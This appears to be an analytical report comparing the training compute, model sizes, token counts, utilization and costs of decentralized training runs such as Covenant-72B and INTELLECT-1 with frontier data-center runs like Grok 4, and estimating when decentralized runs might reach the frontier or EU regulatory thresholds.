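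According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 in language models that anyone can download. The change is easiest to see in dense models of almost the same size. In the table, the ratio for Qwen2-72B comes from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, and the ratio for Qwen2.5-72B comes from Tramel. The other ratios are token counts divided by parameter counts.

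| Model | Year | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 29 |
| Qwen2-72B | 2024 | 73 billion | 7 trillion | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 72 billion | Up to 18 trillion | 250 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 15 |

Small models are trained on far more tokens per parameter. The smallest model described in *K2-Horizon* (2026) has 0.9 billion parameters and was pretrained on 5.03 trillion tokens, or about 5,700 per parameter. It was trained on 4.6 times as much text as Covenant-72B, with about an eighteenth of the compute.

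Covenant-72B doesn't seem to be much worse than the older models in the table. Lidin and colleagues found that it beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU, by 67.1% to 65.6%, with a little over half as many training tokens. It did worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, scoring 80.6% against 84.3%. The team attributes the weaker results mainly to differences in data quality and training recipes. But Covenant AI had better web text to choose from than Meta had in 2023, so the comparison can't show how much a longer run would have helped.

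### Why headline parameter counts mislead

Most leading open models are now mixtures of experts, but their names and announcements usually emphasize the total parameter count rather than the active one.

Comparing models by total parameter count can be misleading. Marin's latest model, Marin 535B-A23B, has 535 billion parameters, almost the same as PaLM's 540 billion, and its training took almost the same compute, about 2.5e24 FLOP. But PaLM used all its parameters for every token, while the Marin model uses about 23 billion, so Marin could train on 23 times as many tokens.

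Covenant-72B looks small by total parameters. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, 39 times as many. However, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* gives the model's active count as 104 billion, only 1.4 times that of Covenant-72B. Other large models have fewer active parameters than Covenant-72B. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 816 billion, of which 42 billion are active. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives active counts for most of the open models released between September and November 2026, and only two of those counts, both for derivatives of Kimi K3, are above 72 billion.

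The active parameter count is the right one for calculating compute, but the total also affects how good a model is, because extra experts add capacity without adding much computation per token. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's 67-billion-parameter model, with 2 billion active, beat the project's older dense 32-billion-parameter model on the tests used to launch the older one, with only a tenth of the compute. Better data and training methods probably contributed too. If even part of the improvement came from the experts, a FLOP used to train a dense model like Covenant-72B yields less capability than one used to train a current mixture of experts, and the compute gap understates the dense model's disadvantage.

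Decentralized projects can't simply copy the design. In the Covenant-72B run, every peer had to hold the entire model and send updates for all of it, and an expert takes up memory whether or not a given token uses it. A common training setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the model, its gradients and the optimizer state, or 1.2 terabytes for Covenant-72B. That is close to the roughly 1.5 terabytes on a server with eight B200s, and Lidin and colleagues had to move some of the data structures used in training out of GPU memory when they weren't in use. A model with 535 billion parameters would need 8.6 terabytes, or about six such servers per peer. Splitting the model between peers, as Pluralis Research does, would avoid this problem, but the machines would have to send each other data at every step.

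### Marin 535B as a yardstick

The leading companies publish neither parameter nor token counts, so Marin 535B-A23B is a useful substitute for their models when comparing model size and training data. The Marin project began at Stanford University and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, which publishes its data, code and training logs. The project trained the model on GPUs from the cloud company CoreWeave, so this was a conventional data-center run.

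Hall planned about three months of pretraining on 18 trillion tokens (*Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, 2026). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gave December 1 as the end date. According to Dial, the run finished early, on November 5, after the full 18 trillion tokens. Raschka dates the base model's release to November 17.

The planned compute was 2.7e24 FLOP, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026), a Chinese news article about the launch. The formula gives slightly less:

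6 × 22.8 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Most of the difference comes from the token count and the output layer. The plan Huxiu quoted assumed 18.75 trillion tokens, and the count of 22.8 billion active parameters probably leaves out the output layer, which has about 0.8 billion more. Using that token count and adding the output layer brings the total to 2.65e24 FLOP. Huxiu also warns that developers count active parameters in different ways, so small differences between models mean little.

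Covenant-72B has 3.2 times as many active parameters as the Marin model but was trained on about a sixteenth as many tokens. The Marin run used about five times as much compute, entirely because it trained on more data.

The table includes two other open models that allow the same comparison. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a Moonshot AI model with 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, including images, audio and video. The ratios are calculated from these figures, using only active parameters for the mixture-of-experts models.

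| Year | Data-center run | Decentralized run | Parameter ratio | Token ratio | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM | GPT-JT | 90 | 221 | 20,000 |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | INTELLECT-1 | 40 | 16 | 630 |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | Consilience | 0.8 | 13 | 10 |
| 2026 | Marin 535B-A23B | Covenant-72B | 0.3 | 16 | 5 |
| 2026 | Inkling | Covenant-72B | 0.6 | 41 | 23 |

The compute ratios for 2025 and 2026 understate the gap between decentralized and frontier runs, because none of these open models was close to being the largest run of its year. Grok 4, for example, used about 200 times as much compute as Marin 535B-A23B. The lower rows are still useful for comparing model size with training data. Each of the three data-center models has fewer active parameters than the decentralized model beside it but was trained on at least 13 times as many tokens.

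Token ratios are approximate because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026) reports a training set of 12.5 trillion tokens using the developer's own tokenizer, but more than 15 trillion using any of the other tokenizers it compares. An error of about 20% matters little when the ratio is 13 or more.

### What about the largest closed models?

A closed run on the scale of Grok 4 almost certainly used both a much larger model and more text than Covenant-72B did. Reaching 5e26 FLOP with only 72 billion active parameters would have required about 1,160 trillion tokens, 26 times as many as Thinking Machines Lab used for Inkling.

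How much of the gap comes from model size and how much from training data depends on the number of tokens per parameter, which outsiders have to guess. The table shows the split for a 5e26 FLOP run, the stand-in for the largest run of 2026, if all of that compute went into pretraining. The Chinchilla rule is a ratio of 20, and Kimi K2's ratio is about 480. Vladimir Nesov assumed 120 in the original estimate for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and later used 60 for some of the company's other models.

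| Assumed tokens per active parameter | Active parameters | Tokens | Parameter ratio to Covenant-72B | Token ratio to Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 28 | 37 |
| 60 | 1.2 trillion | 71 trillion | 16 | 64 |
| 120 | 830 billion | 100 trillion | 12 | 91 |
| 480 | 420 billion | 200 trillion | 6 | 180 |

The token ratio is larger in every row because Covenant-72B saw so few tokens per parameter. The last row is the least plausible, since 200 trillion tokens would be more than four times the largest training set disclosed for any model in this comparison. A company could reach that total by repeating text, but each repetition helps less.

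Direct evidence about model size is scarce. Nesov guessed that Mythos 5 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters, 18 times as many as Covenant-72B, but that number follows from an estimated 1.3e27 FLOP of pretraining compute and the assumed ratio of 120. Outside guesses can be far off. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, written before Moonshot AI released the model files, estimated that Kimi K3 had 50 billion active parameters. The true number was about twice that, even though the company had already disclosed the total and the number of experts used per token.

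Token counts are slightly better documented. Microsoft AI (2026) disclosed that it pretrained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as Covenant-72B was trained on. If the largest run of 2026 also used 30 trillion tokens, it would have needed 2.8 trillion active parameters to reach 5e26 FLOP. That is 39 times as many as Covenant-72B has, so model size would account for more of the gap than training data.

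## What explains the gap: fewer chips, shorter runs or lost efficiency?

Decentralized runs use less compute mainly because they have far fewer chips. The Covenant-72B run used about 135 GPUs at a time, while frontier runs use tens or hundreds of thousands. Covenant-72B trained for nearly as long as a frontier run and lost only about 5% of its time to communication. Removing every known inefficiency would have made its network roughly four times as productive, far short of closing a gap of about 1,000-fold.

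### Breaking a run into factors

The result of a training run depends on five factors:

useful compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time × learning efficiency

Multiplying the first four gives the training compute in FLOP. Utilization here is the share of time the chips spend computing, multiplied by the share of their peak speed they reach while computing. Learning efficiency is a correction for low-communication training, because a model usually learns somewhat less from each operation when peers train alone for many steps than when chips share their results constantly.

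The table compares the two best-documented decentralized runs with xAI's Grok 4 on everything except learning efficiency, which is discussed separately below. The values are calculated from the inputs explained after the table.

| Factor | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Grok 4 | Grok 4 ÷ Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 82 H100s | 135 B200s | 100,000 H100s (assumed) | 740 |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit FLOP/s) | 9.9e14 | 2.25e15 | 9.9e14 | 0.44 |
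| Share of peak speed while computing | 35% | 24% | 57% | 2.4 |
| Share of time computing | 82% | 94.5% | Included in the row above | 1.06 |
| Days of training rounds | 30 | 81 | 102 | 1.3 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 6e22 | 4.8e23 | 5e26 | 1,000 |

On a logarithmic scale, the number and speed of the chips account for 83% of the gap between Grok 4 and Covenant-72B. The share of peak speed the chips reached accounts for about 13%, the length of the run for 3% and communication for 1%.

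#### Where the numbers come from

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, so the length of the run depends on how many chips it used. xAI's Colossus 1 site had the computing power of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI. The run would have lasted 102 days on 100,000 H100s and 51 days on 200,000. If it used 200,000, hardware would explain more than 90% of the gap.

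Reaching 5e26 FLOP in that many chip-hours requires running the H100s at 57% of their peak 16-bit speed, more than large runs usually achieve. xAI may have done part of the work with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process twice as fast. Otherwise the compute estimate may be too high, since 40% of the 16-bit peak would give only 3.5e26 FLOP.

For Covenant-72B, the settings in the technical report give the network's actual rate. The contributing peers processed about 199 million tokens in each round, which took 20 minutes of computing plus 70 seconds of communication:

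6 × 72.7 billion × 199 million ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

During the 20 minutes of computing alone, the rate was 7.2e16 FLOP/s, or 24% of the theoretical peak of 135 B200s. Some peers had more than the required eight GPUs, so the true percentage may be lower.

The average number of GPUs is harder to estimate for INTELLECT-1, because the number of servers kept changing. Jaghouar and colleagues report that training was about 80% complete at step 74,700, which implies some 93,000 steps in total. They also give a batch of 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. This must be the batch for one server, because 93,000 batches of that size would cover only a tenth of the run's trillion tokens. The run therefore used an average of about ten servers, or 82 GPUs.

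The same settings imply that each GPU ran at 35% of its peak speed. Jaghouar and colleagues report 43%, probably because they also count attention operations, which relate the tokens in a passage to one another. The formula 6 × N × D omits these operations, which are substantial when passages are long. The paper's lower figures of 36–41% already account for time lost to communication, so multiplying them by the share of time spent computing would count that loss twice.

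#### Is low utilization a result of decentralization?

Covenant-72B's 24% utilization is below the 30–50% of large corporate runs, but one conventional data-center run in 2026 was no more efficient. Huxiu reports that Marin 535B-A23B was to train for about three months on 11 Nvidia GB200 NVL72 systems, each with 72 GPUs. To perform the planned 2.7e24 FLOP in that time, the 792 GPUs needed to reach only about 17% of their peak speed.

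The two runs aren't fully comparable, because a mixture of experts is harder to run efficiently than a dense model. Still, slow internet links can't be the only reason for low utilization. The fixed length of the computing period may also have lowered Covenant-72B's utilization. A fast peer that finished its steps before the 20 minutes were up may have waited for the other peers, and the reported 94.5% would include that wait as computing time.

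### How many chips do the two sides have?

A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so the 135 B200s contributing to Covenant-72B were equivalent to about 307 H100s. Covenant AI accepted updates from at most 20 peers per round, so no more than 160 B200s could have contributed to any round unless some peers used more than eight.

Epoch AI assumes that a large OpenAI run uses between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s. It measures whole sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak performance. The largest site had 370,000 in October 2025, a month after Covenant-72B started training, and 760,000 in May 2026. The May 2026 figure is about 2,500 times the hardware used to train Covenant-72B, although a company rarely devotes a whole site to one run.

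The gap in electricity use is similar. Epoch AI's *The largest AI data centers by power capacity* (2026) lists the New Carlisle site that Amazon built for Anthropic as the largest in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts. A server with eight B200s draws up to about 14 kilowatts, so Covenant-72B's active peers together needed about a third of a megawatt.

However, the computing power of decentralized networks has grown about as fast as that of the largest single sites. Between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the average computing power in use grew from 82 to 307 H100-equivalents, or 3.7-fold in roughly 13 months. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months, or 3.6-fold over the same period. This fits the roughly constant gap in training compute since 2024.

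### Did the decentralized runs stop too early?

Covenant-72B's training rounds would have taken 81 days without interruptions. The true figure may be slightly higher, because Lidin and colleagues number the last round 6,190, and 6,190 rounds would take 91 days. The token total would then imply an average of 15 contributing peers, instead of the reported 16.9, and a rate of 6.1e16 FLOP/s. The run lasted at least 108 calendar days.

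These durations are normal for a frontier run. Epoch AI estimates that the OpenAI run took 90 to 165 days. INTELLECT-1 was shorter, at 42 days, and its training rounds would have filled only about 30 of them. Some of the remaining time went to pauses of 30 to 60 minutes while new servers downloaded the model. Once, 4 of 12 servers dropped out at the same time, and Prime Intellect had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

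Longer runs would close only part of the gap. Epoch AI found that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. But runs of more than about nine months are probably not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who started too early. Nine months of uninterrupted training would have given Covenant-72B 3.4 times as much compute and left a gap of about 300-fold.

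### How much time does communication take?

The Covenant-72B peers spent 70 seconds exchanging updates for every 20 minutes of computing, or 5.5% of their time. Lidin and colleagues compare this with INTELLECT-1, where exchanging updates took 8.3 minutes for every 38 minutes of computing, or 17.9% of the time. A network with no delays would therefore have sped up Covenant-72B by 6% and INTELLECT-1 by 22%.

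Greater distances between servers made INTELLECT-1's exchanges much slower. When all the servers were in the United States, a typical exchange took 103 seconds, and the servers were computing 95.7% of the time. Adding servers in Europe raised the exchange time to 382 seconds, and adding Asia raised it to 469. The servers passed pieces of the update around a ring, so the slowest link limited the speed of the whole exchange. Prime Intellect's software kept measuring the links and rearranging the ring to avoid slow ones, but a fast link could suddenly become slow, and some global exchanges took twice as long as usual.

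Covenant AI needed less time than INTELLECT-1, even though its model was seven times as large, because it sent smaller messages. A peer sent only the 64 largest changes from every block of 4,096 parameters. It rounded each change to 2 bits and used another 12 bits to mark its position. The peer stored most of what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small changes that kept recurring would eventually be sent. The compression made each message 146 times smaller, or about 2 gigabytes. INTELLECT-1 rounded every change to 8 bits but left none out, so its messages were about 10 gigabytes.

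However, the 70 seconds do not match the connection speeds in the technical report. Uploading 2 gigabytes at the stated 110 megabits per second takes about 145 seconds, and downloading the updates of 19 other peers at 500 megabits per second takes another ten minutes. Either the peers had much faster connections, or the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would reduce the total to about a minute and a half. Lidin and colleagues measured the 70 seconds, so 94.5% is probably right for the peers that took part, but a peer with the stated speeds would have spent more than a third of its time communicating.

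### Is the largest data center 300 or 4,000 times as fast?

In December 2025, Epoch AI put the "effective throughput" of Covenant AI's network at 9e17 FLOP/s and that of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, a frontier data center, at 3e20 FLOP/s, about 300 times as much. This gap is much smaller than the thousandfold gap between training runs.

The figure of 9e17 FLOP/s for the network is about 13 times the rate calculated from Covenant-72B's settings. The network can't have trained at that speed, because the whole run would then have taken six days.

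Epoch AI doesn't explain how it arrived at the figure, but it is almost exactly the theoretical peak of the hardware. The run's active peers, including those whose updates did not count, had at least 195 B200s. Each B200 can perform about 4.5e15 8-bit operations per second, which gives 8.8e17 in total. For Fairwater, Epoch AI assumed that the chips would reach only 30% of their 8-bit peak. It therefore seems that Epoch AI compares a theoretical maximum for the network with a realistic rate for the data center.

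Another passage in the same article supports the lower rate. Epoch AI writes that today's largest decentralized networks could grow 30-fold to match the peak of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins. Folding@home reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s, so Epoch AI's figure for today's largest networks must have been about 8e16 FLOP/s, close to the 6.8e16 calculated here.

*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) also provides an independent check on the Fairwater figure. It estimates that the site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month using 16-bit numbers, or about 1.9e20 FLOP/s at 2.1e25 FLOP per run.

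The table shows how much the choice of measure matters.

| Measure | Covenant-72B network (FLOP/s) | Fairwater Atlanta (FLOP/s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published figures | 9e17 | 3e20 | 300 |
| Theoretical 8-bit peak for both | 8.8e17 | 1e21 | 1,100 |
| Training rate, with Fairwater using 16-bit numbers | 6.8e16 | 1.9e20 | 2,700 |
| Training rate, with Fairwater using 8-bit numbers | 6.8e16 | 3e20 | 4,400 |

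Compared on the same measure, the data center was about 1,100 to 4,400 times as fast. The last two rows are the most relevant to training because they compare how fast each side could train a model. They also show that the gap between finished runs understates the difference in available computing power, because Grok 4 was trained before Fairwater Atlanta reached this size.

### What happened to the rejected work?

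Covenant-72B lost more efficiency to open participation than to communication. The validator left out some of the active peers' updates in each round, so about 31% of the submitted work had no effect on the model. Participants whose honest work was left out still paid for their hardware and electricity.

INTELLECT-1 avoided most of this loss by approving its participants in advance. Frontier developers own or rent all their machines and don't need to check whether the operators are cheating.

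If every active peer's work had counted, communication had taken no time and the GPUs had reached 40% of their peak speed, the network would have performed about 1.2e24 FLOP in 81 days, 2.6 times as much as it did. Even then, Grok 4's training would have used about 400 times as much compute as the network.

### How much learning is lost when peers train apart?

Raw compute also doesn't account for a small loss in model quality. The peers' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them produces a slightly worse model than synchronizing at every step would.

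The most detailed measurements come from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The Google team compared ordinary training with DiLoCo on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The DiLoCo runs used one, two, four or eight replicas, which are copies of the model that each train alone for 30 steps between exchanges. The total amount of training text stayed at 20 tokens per parameter, regardless of the number of replicas. The team searched for the best learning rate and batch size for every combination, so that poor settings would not put either method at a disadvantage.

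With eight replicas, the loss was always higher than in ordinary training, but the difference shrank as the models grew. The last column shows this difference in terms of compute, calculated from the team's results.

| Parameters | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, eight replicas | Increase | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | 3.621 | 3.9% | 2.2 times |
| 335 million | 2.784 | 2.841 | 2.0% | 1.5 times |
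| 1.3 billion | 2.460 | 2.493 | 1.3% | 1.3 times |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | 2.351 | 1.1% | 1.25 times |

Converting loss to compute relies on a curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to their ordinary runs, in which loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the model's size. Lowering the loss by 1.1% takes a model about 12% larger, trained on 12% more text, which raises the compute by about 25%.

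Drawing on the same study, Epoch AI says that going from one to eight nodes is like cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. That matches the result for models with 335 million parameters, but the effective reduction was only about half as large for the largest models in the table.

#### Does the penalty disappear in large models?

With two replicas, DiLoCo had a slightly lower loss than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, and again at 4 billion and 10 billion. A single replica also did better than ordinary training at every size, even though it had no others to exchange updates with. DiLoCo adds a second, less frequent update that carries over some momentum from earlier ones, and this seems to help even with one replica.

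The results with four replicas are less encouraging. DiLoCo's loss was still 0.18% higher than ordinary training's at 4 billion parameters, about where the fitted curves predict it will overtake, and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The gap is small, equivalent to about 6% of compute at the larger size, but it had stopped shrinking. The team did not train the two largest models with eight replicas, so the table's trend may not continue at those sizes either.

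Training on more text doesn't seem to reduce efficiency further. The comparison between the methods changed little when Charles and colleagues used 4 or 16 times as much text per parameter, though they tested this with at most four replicas. Exchanging updates less often raised the loss, but by less in larger models. This is relevant to INTELLECT-1, which exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every 30.

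#### From eight replicas to 10,000

A decentralized run would need far more than eight peers to match the frontier. With peers as fast as Covenant-72B's, it would need about 14,000 to match Grok 4's compute in 100 days. Epoch AI therefore extrapolates to 10,000 nodes and estimates a sixfold penalty. It appears to assume that each eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the penalty by 1.5. Going from 1 node to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6.

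The result depends heavily on the starting figure. With the 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters, the penalty at 10,000 nodes would be 2.7. The formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to all their DiLoCo results at once gives almost 9. The study used at most eight replicas, so all these figures are rough guesses at best. The penalty depends on the number of peers rather than chips, so a network of fewer but larger peers would lose less.

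The same method gives a much less speculative efficiency penalty, a factor of 1.4 to 1.7, for Covenant-72B, which had about 17 contributing peers. Adjusting for that penalty would widen the compute gap to Grok 4 from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 1,400 to 1,800. The true penalty could be lower because Covenant AI used SparseLoCo, which Lidin and colleagues say outperforms standard DiLoCo despite its smaller messages.

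#### Does the penalty show up in test results?

Comparing finished models gives a rough check on lost efficiency. LLM360 K2, a conventionally trained model with 65 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, used about 14% more compute than Covenant-72B. K2 scored higher on four of the seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, and Covenant-72B scored higher on the other three. One of those three was MMLU, where Covenant-72B led by 67.1% to 65.5%. That lead probably came from the choice of data, because Covenant-72B had scored 62.5% before a short final phase of training on higher-quality text.

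Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on its capabilities index, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time with similar training compute. INTELLECT-1 did better on MMLU but worse on HellaSwag than Meta's older LLaMA-7B, which used about 30% less compute.

A severalfold efficiency penalty would probably have been visible in these comparisons, but differences in training data could easily hide a 1.5-fold penalty.

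### Is the real obstacle compute, or bandwidth and memory?

Slow connections added little time to the existing runs, but they could still explain the gap indirectly by keeping most of the world's computers out. Each Covenant-72B peer needed a server with eight B200s to hold the whole model, and a faster connection than most homes have. If ordinary gaming PCs could have joined, the network might have been much larger.

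Bandwidth would also be a bigger problem at larger scale. Charles and colleagues simulated training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with an exchange every 100 steps. To keep the chips computing 95% of the time, the links between sites would need about 34 gigabits per second, a tenth of what ordinary training requires but far more than a typical internet connection offers. Compression like Covenant AI's would reduce the bandwidth needed. However, each Covenant-72B peer downloaded every other peer's updates, so the traffic per peer grows with the size of the network. With 1,000 peers, each would have to download about 2 terabytes per round, unless the updates were combined first.

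Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* argues that neither bandwidth nor memory is a fundamental barrier. It puts internet connections at about 200 megabits per second, against about 500 gigabits inside a data center, but points out that researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over such connections at about half the normal speed by splitting its layers between machines. Memory need not exclude small devices either, because one layer of Llama 3 70B needs only about 2 gigabytes. Pluralis has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model is tiny by current standards. But Macrocosmos has since split a 100-billion-parameter model between single GPUs in different data centers, and those GPUs were training more than 80% of the time.

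The way the projects ended their runs is stronger evidence that a shortage of compute is the main obstacle. Training on more text doesn't require larger messages or more memory, so a project limited only by bandwidth or memory could have kept the same peers running and processed several trillion more tokens. Instead, all three large pretraining runs stopped at around one trillion. Macrocosmos ended its run early to save money, and Covenant AI had to stretch its schedule because too few peers took part. Prime Intellect started INTELLECT-1 with only four servers and chose a learning-rate schedule that let it decide later how long to train, depending on how much compute people contributed.

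Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion from the engineering side. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculates that halving the precision of the messages and sending only a quarter of the changes would allow a model eight times as large. If the training data grew in proportion, the run would use 64 times the compute. Covenant AI trained a model seven times as large as INTELLECT-1, but on hardly any more text, so its compute rose only eightfold. Better compression had removed the limit on model size, but the network didn't have enough chips to take full advantage of that compression.

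#### What the runs would cost

The cost gap is smaller than the compute gap, but still large. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, or about $2 per H100-hour. Renting servers for all of Covenant-72B's active peers for 81 days would have cost about $2.4 million, at Cruz's rate of $50 an hour for a server with eight B200s. INTELLECT-1 used about 59,000 H100-hours, worth about $120,000 at $2 each.

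Grok 4 cost about 200 times as much as Covenant-72B but used 1,000 times the compute, so the decentralized run was about five times as expensive per operation. Rejected work and lower utilization account for most of the difference, and a higher rental price accounts for the rest. If Grok 4's chips reached only 40% of their peak speed, the decentralized run was about 3.5 times as expensive per operation. These costs are based on rental prices and may differ from actual spending, since some participants owned their hardware and may have had cheap electricity.

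The memory requirement also made joining expensive. Each peer needed eight B200s, which would have cost about $97,000 to rent for the length of the run. Few volunteers can afford that, so Covenant AI had to attract participants with payments in cryptocurrency. Methods that work on smaller machines would make joining cheaper, but each machine would contribute less compute.

A single donor can provide more computing power than any of these networks has gathered. The family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, donated computing time for Marin 535B-A23B, according to Open Athena. That run was planned for 792 GPUs, about six times as many as Covenant-72B's contributing peers had.

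## When could decentralized runs reach the frontier or the legal thresholds?

Decentralized runs would match frontier runs in about five years if their compute grew 20-fold a year and frontier compute grew fivefold. Since 2024, however, both have grown at roughly the same rate, and if that continues, decentralized runs will never catch up. Legal thresholds are much closer because they don't rise with the frontier. Covenant-72B already exceeds the compute level above which the EU generally treats a model as general-purpose. A run with 21 times as much compute would reach the EU's threshold for models with "systemic risk".

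### The catch-up calculation

If decentralized compute grows 20-fold in a year and frontier compute fivefold, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size. The time until it reaches 1 is

years = ln(gap) ÷ ln(decentralized growth ÷ frontier growth)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a gap of 1,000, this gives

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) = 6.91 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 5.0 years

Epoch AI estimates that decentralized runs would take five and a half years to reach the frontier, which corresponds to a roughly 2,000-fold gap in compute. Counting from its December 2025 article, that would be mid-2031.

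The time needed to close the gap depends far more on the growth rates than on the gap's exact size. At these growth rates, a 600-fold gap would close in 4.6 years and a 2,700-fold gap in 5.7. The table applies the formula above to a 1,000-fold gap at different growth rates.

| Decentralized growth per year | Frontier grows 5-fold | Frontier grows 4-fold | Frontier grows 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
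| 20-fold (Epoch AI's rate since 2020) | 5.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 13-fold (GPT-JT to Covenant-72B) | 7.2 years | 5.9 years | 4.7 years |
| 6.5-fold (highest estimate from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B) | 26 years | 14 years | 8.9 years |
| 5-fold | Never | 31 years | 14 years |
| 2.8-fold (INTELLECT-1 to December 2026) | Never | Never | Never |

The first row is the least realistic, because neither trend is likely to last five years. If they did, the frontier run would then use about 1.6e30 FLOP, over 3,000 times as much as Grok 4. That one run would cost about $400 billion if the cost per operation started at Grok 4's estimated level and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), global investment in AI chips and data centers was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

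Frontier growth will probably slow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. A company can outgrow the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it. Once the leading companies hold most of the chips, they can grow only as fast as chip production allows. Slower frontier growth would help decentralized projects catch up, but only if their own growth didn't slow too.

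### Is there enough hardware to keep growing?

Epoch AI gauges how far decentralized training could grow by comparing it with the world's stock of AI chips, the largest volunteer computing project and the Bitcoin network.

#### The world's AI chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI counted chips with the computing power of about 15.7 million H100s. The largest data centers each held the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, less than 2% of the total. Epoch AI later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta probably used less than half of those.

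Enough hardware exists for a decentralized run to match Grok 4's compute. At the share of peak speed that Covenant-72B achieved, a network would need about 260,000 H100-equivalents to do so in 100 days, or 1.6% of a stock of 16 million (calculated from those figures).

The comparison assumes that many of these chips are idle and that their owners would lend them. Epoch AI writes that a significant fraction could be idle for long periods, but does not measure it. Its later article lists many likely users outside the five leading labs, including smaller language-model developers, companies that run open models, and systems for recommendations, video, biology and robotics. The article also reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a large surplus.

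The leading companies may also take up much of what is left. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. They would hold about 80% within five years.

Growth of 20-fold a year would be impossible under those assumptions. The GPUs contributing to Covenant-72B were equivalent to about 307 H100s. Five years of 20-fold growth would take such a network to 980 million H100-equivalents, while everyone other than OpenAI and Anthropic would have about 780 million in total. Better use of each chip could cut the requirement to perhaps a quarter, but the network would still need almost a third of that 780 million.

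#### Folding@home

The protein-simulation project Folding@home reached 2.43e18 FLOP/s at its peak, during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Epoch AI multiplies this speed by 100 days:

2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about as much as GPT-4 took, and 44 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The calculation assumes that every machine would train at its full rated speed for 100 days. Covenant-72B's GPUs averaged 23% of their rated speed, including time lost to communication. At that rate, the total falls to 4.8e24 FLOP, ten times the current record. Epoch AI says that today's largest networks could grow 30-fold to reach Folding@home's size, but this figure has the same problem because it compares Folding@home's theoretical speed with the speed today's networks achieve. In theoretical speed, Folding@home was only about eight times as fast as the GPUs contributing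 to Covenant-72B.

Kryś and colleagues put Folding@home's peak at about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors, with the GPUs supplying 94% of the speed. That works out to about 8 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, less than 1% of an H100's speed. The whole project had the rated speed of about 2,500 H100s. The same number of volunteers would have faster cards today, so they could exceed that peak.

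Kryś and colleagues warn against applying Folding@home's raw total to AI training because the work is so different. A volunteer's computer can run part of a protein simulation on its own and send back the result, whereas training needs machines that can hold all or part of a large model and keep exchanging updates. Folding@home is better evidence of how many people will donate computing time to a popular cause than of how much training their computers could do.

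#### Bitcoin

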